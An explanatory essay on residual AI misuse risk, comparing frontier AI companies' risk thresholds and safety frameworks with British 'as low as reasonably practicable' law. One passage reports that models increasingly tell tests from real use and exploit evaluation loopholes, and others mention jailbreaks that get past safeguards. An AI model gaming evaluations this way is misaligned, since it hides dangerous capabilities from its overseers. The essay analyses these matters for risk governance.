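# Reducing AI misuse risk that is already below the risk threshold

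## What are AI risk thresholds, and what risk is left once they are met?

An AI risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept from an AI system. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, use these limits, or simpler stand-ins for them, to decide when a model needs extra safeguards and whether they may release it. A safeguard is any measure that makes a released model harder to misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening conversations with a second program called a classifier, checking customers' identities, or closing accounts. No set of safeguards stops every misuse, so a model that meets its threshold still carries some risk. British safety law has long required employers and operators of factories and nuclear plants to keep reducing permitted risks as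 far as is reasonably practicable. Whether AI developers should have a similar continuing duty is a newer and much less settled question.

### Risk and misuse

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition and considers benefits separately, as the reason for tolerating a given amount of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a user, as opposed to an accident or a malfunction. For example, someone with little laboratory training might ask a model for the missing steps in making a dangerous pathogen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber case in which a criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses, write convincing phishing messages and generate malicious code, and then holds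 small firms to ransom.

Both cases are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks.

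Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a single figure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Some invented numbers show how it works. A thousand ransom attempts a year, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $1 million each, come to $20 million of expected harm. If every gang then gets hold of a model that lifts the success rate to 5%, the figure is $50 million. Safeguards that bring the rate back down to 3% leave $30 million.

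### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm. It might state, for example, that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades.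 In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts and found wide agreement that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

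Companies rely mostly on capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A developer can test a model before release by giving it biology questions or a simulated corporate network to break into. To estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how many people want to carry out a biological or cyber attack, how skilled they are, whether they would use this model, and how well society would cope with the attack. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable, for now, to be the sole basis for decisions. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would push the risk too high, and then base decisions mainly on capabilities.

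However, a capability is only a proxy for harm. A test of a model's hacking skill mainly helps the developer estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and is little help in predicting how many attempts there will be. Expected harm also depends on how the model is released, so Anterola and colleagues scale it down where the developer restricts access to trusted customers, and allow it to rise where anyone can download the model and strip out its protections. A moderately capable model that anyone can download could therefore do more damage than a far more capable one limited to fifty vetted customers. Judging by capability alone can also overstate risk. A company that considers only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, may restrict a model that few malicious people could ever reach.

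The companies also measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Saying that a model has met its threshold is therefore of little use without specifying whose threshold it was.

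The limited common ground on risk thresholds dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to go ahead with a model only if it judges that the residual risks would stay below them. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Companies may define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. They also promise to identify further mitigations, but only "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined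 thresholds", so the wording does not require a company already below its thresholds to reduce risk further.

### The risk that remains

Risk managers call the level of risk before any safeguards inherent risk, and the level after them residual risk. In the ransom example, inherent risk was $50 million a year and residual risk was $30 million a year. Residual misuse risk is the expected harm from deliberate misuse that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier model is safe, describes a "risk owner" or duty holder in safety-critical industries who must decide whether to accept the residual risk or put more resources into reducing it.

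AI companies increasingly talk about marginal risk instead, which is the harm a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The amount depends heavily on the baseline. The safeguarded model in the example adds $10 million a year in harm compared with a world without AI. If a rival's model already lets gangs succeed 3% of the time, the safeguarded model adds nothing, although the victims still lose $30 million.

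The comparison makes sense when a downloadable model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, because withholding it would protect hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly treats the added risk of such a model as minimal. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each release looks harmless compared with the last one while the total risk rises unnoticed.

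Models both above and below a capability threshold can pose residual misuse risk. A model that the developer's tests have placed below the threshold may have few safeguards, since nothing has triggered them, and a very large number of users. The company largely decides how much protection such a model gets. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that requires a halt if a model reaches the critical level and its risk cannot be mitigated, but below that level commits the company to considering both risks and benefits. The test result may also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

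A model that has crossed the threshold can help with serious harm, and its developer has released it because it judges the safeguards adequate. How much risk remains depends almost entirely on whether that judgement is right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, describes publicly available biochemical misuse capabilities that surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, with safeguards that users can consistently circumvent. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on the production models of seven developers. Someone who gets past a safeguard may still lack the materials, money or skill to cause a disaster, but safeguards judged adequate do not remove all the risk.

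Two common practices among AI developers make the remaining risk harder to see. Their frameworks tend to judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for adding the dangers up are often absent or only implicit. A model could therefore meet the thresholds for biological and cyber risk without anyone having assessed the combined risk. Developers also often leave no safety margin between the estimated risk and the threshold to allow for testing errors and safeguard failures. Without that margin, a model judged to be below the threshold may actually be above it.

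### Three bands instead of one line

A single threshold separates activities that may go ahead from those that may not. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), instead sorts activities into three bands. The standard account of this scheme is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which developed ideas from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. In 2025 HSE was preparing to republish the scheme on its website and did not intend to change the principles.

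Above an upper threshold, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity may not go ahead unless its operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Below a lower threshold, the risk is broadly acceptable, comparable to the risks that people regard as trivial in their daily lives. Risks between the two thresholds are tolerable. People put up with them in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but the operator must assess the risk properly, keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques have made further reductions possible.

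The middle band is wide. Koessler and colleagues put the British nuclear industry's upper threshold for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant-year, and its lower threshold at 1 in a million. An operator who stopped working on safety as soon as the risk fell below the upper threshold could leave people facing nearly a hundred times the risk that counts as broadly acceptable. Even in the bottom band, operators still have a legal duty to take reasonably practicable safety measures, though HSE would not usually press for more unless such measures are available.

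In practice, an operator whose risk falls in the middle band must be able to answer two questions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for inspectors of major chemical sites and which HSE has since withdrawn, phrases them as "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" One acceptable answer to the second is that the measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test with its own case law.

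Unlike a single pass-or-fail threshold, a three-band scheme still places demands on a developer that has just met the limit. Suppose the developer in the ransom example sets its limit at $35 million of expected harm a year. Its safeguards cut expected harm from $50 million to $30 million, and it releases the model. An engineer then proposes an identity check on certain accounts, which would cost $200,000 a year and lower the gangs' success rate from 3% to 2.5%, reducing expected harm by another $5 million a year. Under a single threshold, the developer can reject the check without giving a reason. If the $35 million is instead the upper threshold of a three-band scheme, the developer is near the top of the tolerable band and must either adopt the check or justify leaving it out.

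The Seoul thresholds are most naturally read as upper thresholds, since they mark the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. A model can stay below them and still be far from broadly acceptable. The comparison with HSE's framework is loose, though, because HSE's figures are annual chances of death, whereas most AI thresholds describe abilities. Without an estimate of the risk, it is hard to tell where in the middle band a given model belongs. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were unsure how many tiers of threshold AI should have. They were more confident that companies may underestimate their risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. This is a weakness of any threshold, and having only one makes it worse.

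In the industries that use ALARP, supporters value it because it may keep efforts to reduce risk going, according to Koessler and colleagues. Critics call it vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. For AI, the choice between a single risk threshold and three risk bands depends on whether a developer still owes the public further safeguards once its model meets the threshold. Some misuse will still get through at that point, and the developer could reduce it further at some cost.

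## What does a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable demand?

A British employer whose risks are already below the upper threshold must still do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce them. This duty requires less than everything physically possible. The courts have worked out how much less, largely in compensation claims brought by injured workers and bereaved families. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in Edwards v National Coal Board.

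### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay with no timber supports, and it hid a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that did not bind to the rock around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. If a road was insecure, the owner's only defence was to prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

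The National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mine, argued that the wall had seemed strong and that if this road needed supports, so did every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The court rejected the comparison with other roads because only those that required support had to have it, and the Board had not assessed which ones did. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner should weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, before any accident happens. The owner escapes liability by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

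The Board lost mainly for lack of evidence. In the High Court's *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* (2020), Mr Justice Martin Spencer noted that all three judges in the Board's case thought it had failed to discharge a "heavy burden". The family had to show that the road was insecure, but the Board then had to show that securing it was not reasonably practicable, and it offered no figures for the risk or the cost. An AI developer under the same rule would lose a case in which nobody knew what an extra safeguard would have cost or prevented. However, unless a precaution is clear and obvious, the High Court expects the injured person to propose it early enough for the employer to answer with evidence.

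### The 1974 Act and HSE's limits

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty from particular workplaces, such as mines and factories, to employers in general. Under section 2, employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 protects everyone else the business might put at risk, including the public. Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that breaching these duties carries criminal penalties, which since 2009 have included up to two years in prison for individuals. Once a prosecutor has established that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

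An employer can breach the duty even if nobody has been hurt. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 means the possibility of danger. But Lord Hope said in R v Chargot (2008) that the Act is not concerned with trivial or fanciful risks and does not aim to eliminate risk entirely.

HSE expects employers to consider hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, allowing for foreseeable behaviour. They must also consider outside events they cannot control but whose consequences they can mitigate. Although HSE deals with workplace hazards, not crime, an AI developer is in a comparable position because it cannot control what criminals want to do but can make its model less useful to them.

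The Act contains no numerical limits. HSE began to supply some after Sir Frank Layfield recommended, in his 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry, that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE applies the nuclear industry's thresholds for the public to other workplaces too. The upper threshold is a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, and the lower is 1 in a million. Workers have the same lower threshold, but their upper threshold is 1 in 1,000. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

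HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction, about a twentieth of the limit for workers, and 1 in 388,565 in services. Even dangerous industries were therefore well inside the middle band, where the pressure to improve comes from the continuing duty to reduce risk rather than the upper limit.

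HSE combined limits with cost comparisons because it thought neither was adequate alone. Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could permit an extreme risk to a few people if removing it were expensive enough. Limits based on worst cases can exaggerate risks and lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit. HSE also considered requiring the best available technology everywhere, but that would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as pharmaceutical factories.

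### How an employer shows compliance

Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), employers at hazardous or complex sites first review how accidents could happen and what precautions are in place. They then identify the relevant good practice, comply with it, and consider what further measures would reduce the risk. They must implement any of these measures that are reasonably practicable.

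Relevant good practice means standards that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has judged to satisfy the law when an employer applies them properly in the right situation. They can come from official codes, HSE's own guidance, standards bodies or trade associations. In most cases, an employer only needs to follow these standards. It rarely has to calculate risks and costs itself, because the people who wrote the standards have already considered them. An employer who prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well.

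HSE warns that a practice may fall short of the duty even if the whole industry follows it. But HSE does not automatically hold every firm to the standard of the most careful ones. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for new staff, tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If AI regulators worked the same way, neither the industry average nor the most cautious developer's safeguards would determine what other developers had to do. Somebody would have to assess the safeguards and endorse a standard.

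For a new technology, there may be no relevant good practice. The employer then follows whatever guidance applies and works out the rest from first principles, comparing the cost of each further measure with the risk it would remove. When an accident could have very serious consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments that failure is improbable.

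The cost of a measure includes installing, running and maintaining it, any lost productivity, and any temporary shutdown. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its work on hazardous installations, subtracts whatever the measure saves the employer, such as the cost of replacing equipment. Whether a company can afford the measure is irrelevant, since otherwise people would be less safe working for a struggling firm than for a rich one.

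These rules would need some adaptation for AI because HSE counts the duty holder's sacrifice, whereas much of the loss from a false refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, falls on the user. HSE has set a precedent for including such losses by counting lost convenience and reduced consumer choice when it appraises new regulations, but employers do not ordinarily include them in their calculations.

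Having estimated both sides, the employer may refuse the measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is how many times greater than the benefit a safety measure's cost must be before an operator may lawfully refuse it. Suppose an explosion at a chemical site would kill 20 people, and a new barrier would cut the annual chance of one from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would fall from 0.01 to 0.002 a year, so the barrier would prevent 0.2 deaths over 25 years. HSE valued preventing a death at £1 million in 2001, which makes the benefit £200,000. If the barrier costs £500,000, or 2.5 times the benefit, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator would still have to build it if the disproportion factor were 3, but could refuse if the factor were 2.

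HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. It believes the factor should rise with the risk, though it accepts that no authoritative case settles this. It insists that the disproportion must always be gross. It also wants the judgement to reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million would not be justified to prevent five bruised knees, but obviously would be to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Much of the argument in practice is about cases between these extremes, where a company and its regulator can agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a measure is compulsory.

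Two further rules prevent employers from choosing the comparison that suits them. If several measures pass the test, the employer must adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if another is almost as good and much cheaper. If a measure is too expensive to apply everywhere, the employer must consider applying it only where the risk is unusually high or the cost unusually low. This second rule generalizes the lesson of Edwards. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that could not reasonably check every customer's identity would still have to consider checking those who wanted help with work on dangerous pathogens.

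HSE usually cannot use the duty to forbid a business outright. If the essence of an enterprise depends on a hazardous design, HSE cannot reject the design for being hazardous and must instead ask how far the operator can reduce its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download might try to argue that open release is the essence of its business.

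### Below the lower threshold

The legal duty still applies in the broadly acceptable band because the 1974 Act has no lower threshold. The bands are HSE's policy, and HSE uses them partly to decide where inspectors should spend their time. Inspectors are seldom sent to an employer who could reduce risk only slightly further. Lord Hope's remark in Chargot is in some tension with this reading of the Act, since a court might decide that some risks in the broadly acceptable band are too trivial for the Act to cover.

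In most workplaces the duty demands little more, because so little risk is left to remove. Suppose 100 workers each face a one-in-a-million annual chance of death. Eliminating the risk entirely would prevent 0.0001 deaths a year, worth £100 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented. Even with a disproportion factor of 3, the employer would not have to spend more than £300 a year, which might cover a warning sign but not a new machine.

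The result is very different when the same hazard threatens a whole country. If 60 million people each face an annual risk of 1 in 10 million, a tenth of HSE's lower threshold, six deaths are expected each year. Removing that risk would be worth £6 million a year before any disproportion factor. HSE recognises that a low average risk to individuals can add up to a total that society will not accept. Misuse of an AI model may create such risks, since the potential victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack are the general public. A lower threshold based only on individual risk could therefore excuse a developer from measures well worth their cost.

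The duty changes over time, because a control that was once too expensive may become reasonably practicable when its price falls. But HSE calls it a fallacy that employers must continually raise their standards. They must adopt a better control only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the extra protection. Operators of old plants may not have to meet the standard for new ones, since retrofitting often costs more. Employers may also relax their precautions if good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people thought.

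### The dispute over gross disproportion

The 1974 Act does not contain the phrase "gross disproportion", and British lawyers disagree about whether it belongs in the test. The main challenge came from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), which concerned hearing loss among knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. Mrs Baker was exposed to about 86 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels but stated that lower levels could still damage some people's hearing. The court had to decide whether employers who kept noise below the official limit had done enough.

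The Court of Appeal had said no, at least from 1978. Lady Justice Smith held that once employers identify a risk they must reduce it unless there is "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by three to two. Lord Mance, in the leading judgment, held that "safe" in the Factories Act 1961 meant safe by the knowledge and standards of the time, which the 1972 code represented. He added that requiring substantial disproportion was "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the employer need only show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

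Elliott and Appleby quote this as a criticism of gross disproportion. Lord Mance was objecting to the word "substantial", although anyone who finds "substantial" too demanding must think the same of "gross". A greater difficulty is that the case did not depend on what was reasonably practicable, because the majority had already found the workplaces safe. Lord Dyson, who agreed with the result, expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself.

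Elliott and Appleby also argue that the judges in Edwards never applied the gross disproportion test, because the Board had produced no evidence to weigh. In Marshall v Gotham, a mining case of 1954, Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk. Elliott and Appleby add that a crime should require a worse failure than a civil wrong. Taking £1.5 million as the value of preventing a death, they suggest that an employer should be liable in civil law for refusing a measure that costs less than this per life saved, but criminally liable only if it costs less than about £0.5 million. In effect they propose a disproportion factor of one for compensation claims and one-third for prosecutions. Their argument for the lower figure relies on the prosecutor having to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the law,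 in which the employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

The High Court took the opposite view in Walsh. Lee Walsh, a delivery worker, suffered serious head injuries in 2013 when he fell about a metre from the back of a van whose tail lift was down. The following month, his employer told staff to keep the lift raised while anyone was working inside. The trial judge, relying on Lord Mance, weighed the risk against the burden and decided that this instruction would not have been proportionate before the accident. Mr Justice Martin Spencer overturned the decision. He held that a "mere balancing act" was not enough and that the employer had to show that the cost and difficulty substantially outweighed the risk. He halved Walsh's damages because Walsh was partly to blame.

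A High Court judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court but does not have to follow a remark that was unnecessary to its decision. HSE's published guidance still uses the traditional test of gross disproportion, although it was under review in 2025. The traditional test therefore has the better support, but it could still be challenged. If Lord Mance's view prevailed, the comparison of cost and risk would be close to the one in an ordinary negligence claim. The duty would still differ from negligence in two ways that Lord Dyson noted: the employer has to prove its case, and a breach is a crime.

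Baker also limits how far a company may rely on an official threshold. Most of the employers could rely on the 1972 code until the late 1980s. Two larger companies could not, because by early 1983 they understood that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding that both were in breach of duty from the start of 1985, which allowed them two years to act. By analogy, a developer could not easily defend itself by pointing to an official threshold if its own research showed that its model was dangerous below that threshold.

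### Four other standards

Other legal systems also expect people to reduce risks beyond a fixed limit, or without one. They differ most in how they treat cost.

| Standard | Field | When reduction may stop | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) | Radiation protection | When a lower dose is not reasonably achievable | Yes, along with social factors |
| As far as possible | Medical devices in the EU | When more reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk | No |
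| So far as is reasonably practicable | Workplaces in most of Australia | When the duty holder has done all that it reasonably can | Yes, after the other factors |
| B less than PL | Negligence claims in the United States | When a precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent | Yes, with no bias towards safety |

ALARA comes closest to a continuing duty below a threshold. Operators must keep radiation doses under a legal limit and then reduce them further where that is reasonable. The reason is an assumption that even small doses below the limit carry some risk of cancer. Regulators generally let operators decline a further reduction without showing that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2025 the US government set out to reconsider ALARA.

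The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer can leave out a second alarm that adds nothing to the first, or a control that would rule out a more effective one, but not a useful control merely because it is expensive. An AI developer under the same rule could not reject an identity check for being too costly, but could reject one that shut out so many legitimate users that the model's benefits fell by more than its risks.

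Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 specifies much of what British judges have left open. The duty holder first considers how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what people know or ought to know about it, and what suitable controls exist. The duty holder considers cost only after that, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some Australian safety engineers think this test differs from ALARP because it starts from the available precautions rather than a target level of risk. In Britain, HSE considers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and ALARP to require the same tests.

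The American formula comes from United States v Carroll Towing Co. (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. If a barge has a 2% chance of breaking loose in a year and would do $1 million of damage, PL is $20,000. The owner is negligent if he refuses to pay $15,000 for an attendant who would prevent the accident, but may do without one if the attendant costs $30,000. If the attendant would only halve the chance of an accident, the benefit is $10,000, and even $15,000 is too much to require.

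The British test could give a different answer at $30,000, because a cost only one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. In an American negligence case, the injured person must also normally prove that the owner was careless. They can claim compensation only after suffering harm, whereas a British employer can commit an offence before any accident happens.

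## What do AI companies' policies and AI laws require once a threshold is met?

None of the main AI companies has taken on a duty like the British one. Most of their policies let the company stop adding misuse safeguards once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and most AI laws leave that judgement to the company. Anthropic goes somewhat further by promising to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and, in some circumstances, to try to match a rival's better ones. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but it has no such rule for general-purpose models.

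### Policies that stop at an acceptable level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires misuse safeguards for any model that reaches the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. "Sufficiently" implies that some level of risk reduction is enough, although "minimize" alone might suggest a continuing effort to lower the risk. The framework does not express that level as a probability or an amount of expected harm.

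To decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm. For each one, they must show that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitoring would catch them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, but the board of directors can reverse the decision.

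The framework lists useful kinds of evidence, such as how much effort testers need to defeat a safeguard and how quickly engineers fix a known jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's protections), but it sets no pass mark for any of them. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The criticism is fair, because two committees following the framework could disagree about whether fixing a serious jailbreak in two days counts as a success or a failure.

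OpenAI also expects to "continuously improve" its safeguards and promises to review them if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But it sets no test for whether they have improved, and the review only restores the safeguards to their original standard. Once OpenAI has approved a model's safeguards, it can therefore reject a cheap addition, such as the identity check in the ransom example, without violating its framework.

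Much misuse falls outside OpenAI's framework. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The ransom gangs in the earlier example, who cost their victims $30 million a year, would fall far below that level. OpenAI set the level high so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and it has other safety measures for lesser harms. But the framework sets no risk threshold for lesser harms and doesn't require OpenAI to keep reducing them.

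A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is "within acceptable levels" after allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must first add enough safeguards to bring it down. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes might undermine that conclusion. A British operator would also have to record why it had rejected further safeguards.

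Meeting a threshold can still demand a lot from a company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then preparing another version of its framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Despite these delays, the test at each stage is still whether the combined protections are "sufficient"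 for the model's capabilities and access.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar stopping point. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

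Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta keeps a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and stops developing a critical-risk model that it cannot make safer. Meta also weighs a model's benefits against its risks. This weighing may justify releasing a useful model with some remaining risk, but it does not commit Meta to reducing that risk further once it is moderate.

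xAI is unusual in publishing a number. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it may deploy a system that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can check a figure like this far more easily than a promise of acceptable risk. But suppose a model answers 4% of such requests, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. Someone who tried 20 different requests would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Cutting the rate to 1% would lower that chance to 18%, yet the model has already passed at 4%. One answer may be of little use to an attacker, and real attempts are not independent, so neither percentage measures actual harm. They do show how much room for improvement a pass can leave.

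### Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve

Anthropic's original 2023 policy also had a stopping point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

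The industry recommendations include a test for misuse safeguards on models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. The policy does not define "significantly". Anthropic expects to meet this test continuously but does not guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting.

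Anthropic itself plans to "maintain or improve on" the protections it already uses for such models. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, controls on who can be exempted from them, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks. The commitment prevents Anthropic from weakening these protections but doesn't require it to improve them, even if a much better classifier has become cheap.

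A separate clause, called "general upleveling", comes closer to a continuing duty. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own does, and that Anthropic could introduce the same improvement at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to match or exceed the competitor's standard, but it doesn't have to delay a model while it does so.

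This clause resembles the British use of relevant good practice, since both treat what other firms have achieved as evidence of what is practicable. However, HSE assesses a practice before its inspectors enforce it, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguard qualifies. Another difference is that Anthropic compares its own cost with the competitor's, not with the risk removed, so the clause does not apply to a cheap and effective safeguard that no competitor has tried.

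Anthropic must also maintain a public roadmap of safety goals and report whether it achieves them. The goals are not binding, but they can lead to work on models that already have safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Finding more jailbreaks reduces the risk only if Anthropic then fixes them.

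Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. This test weighs the models' total benefits against their total risk, so a very useful model could pass easily. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion a year in benefits and causes $30 million in expected harm. The benefits justify the harm, but a $200,000 identity check that prevents $5 million of it would still be worthwhile. Under ALARP, the developer would have to consider the check separately, however large the model's total benefits were.

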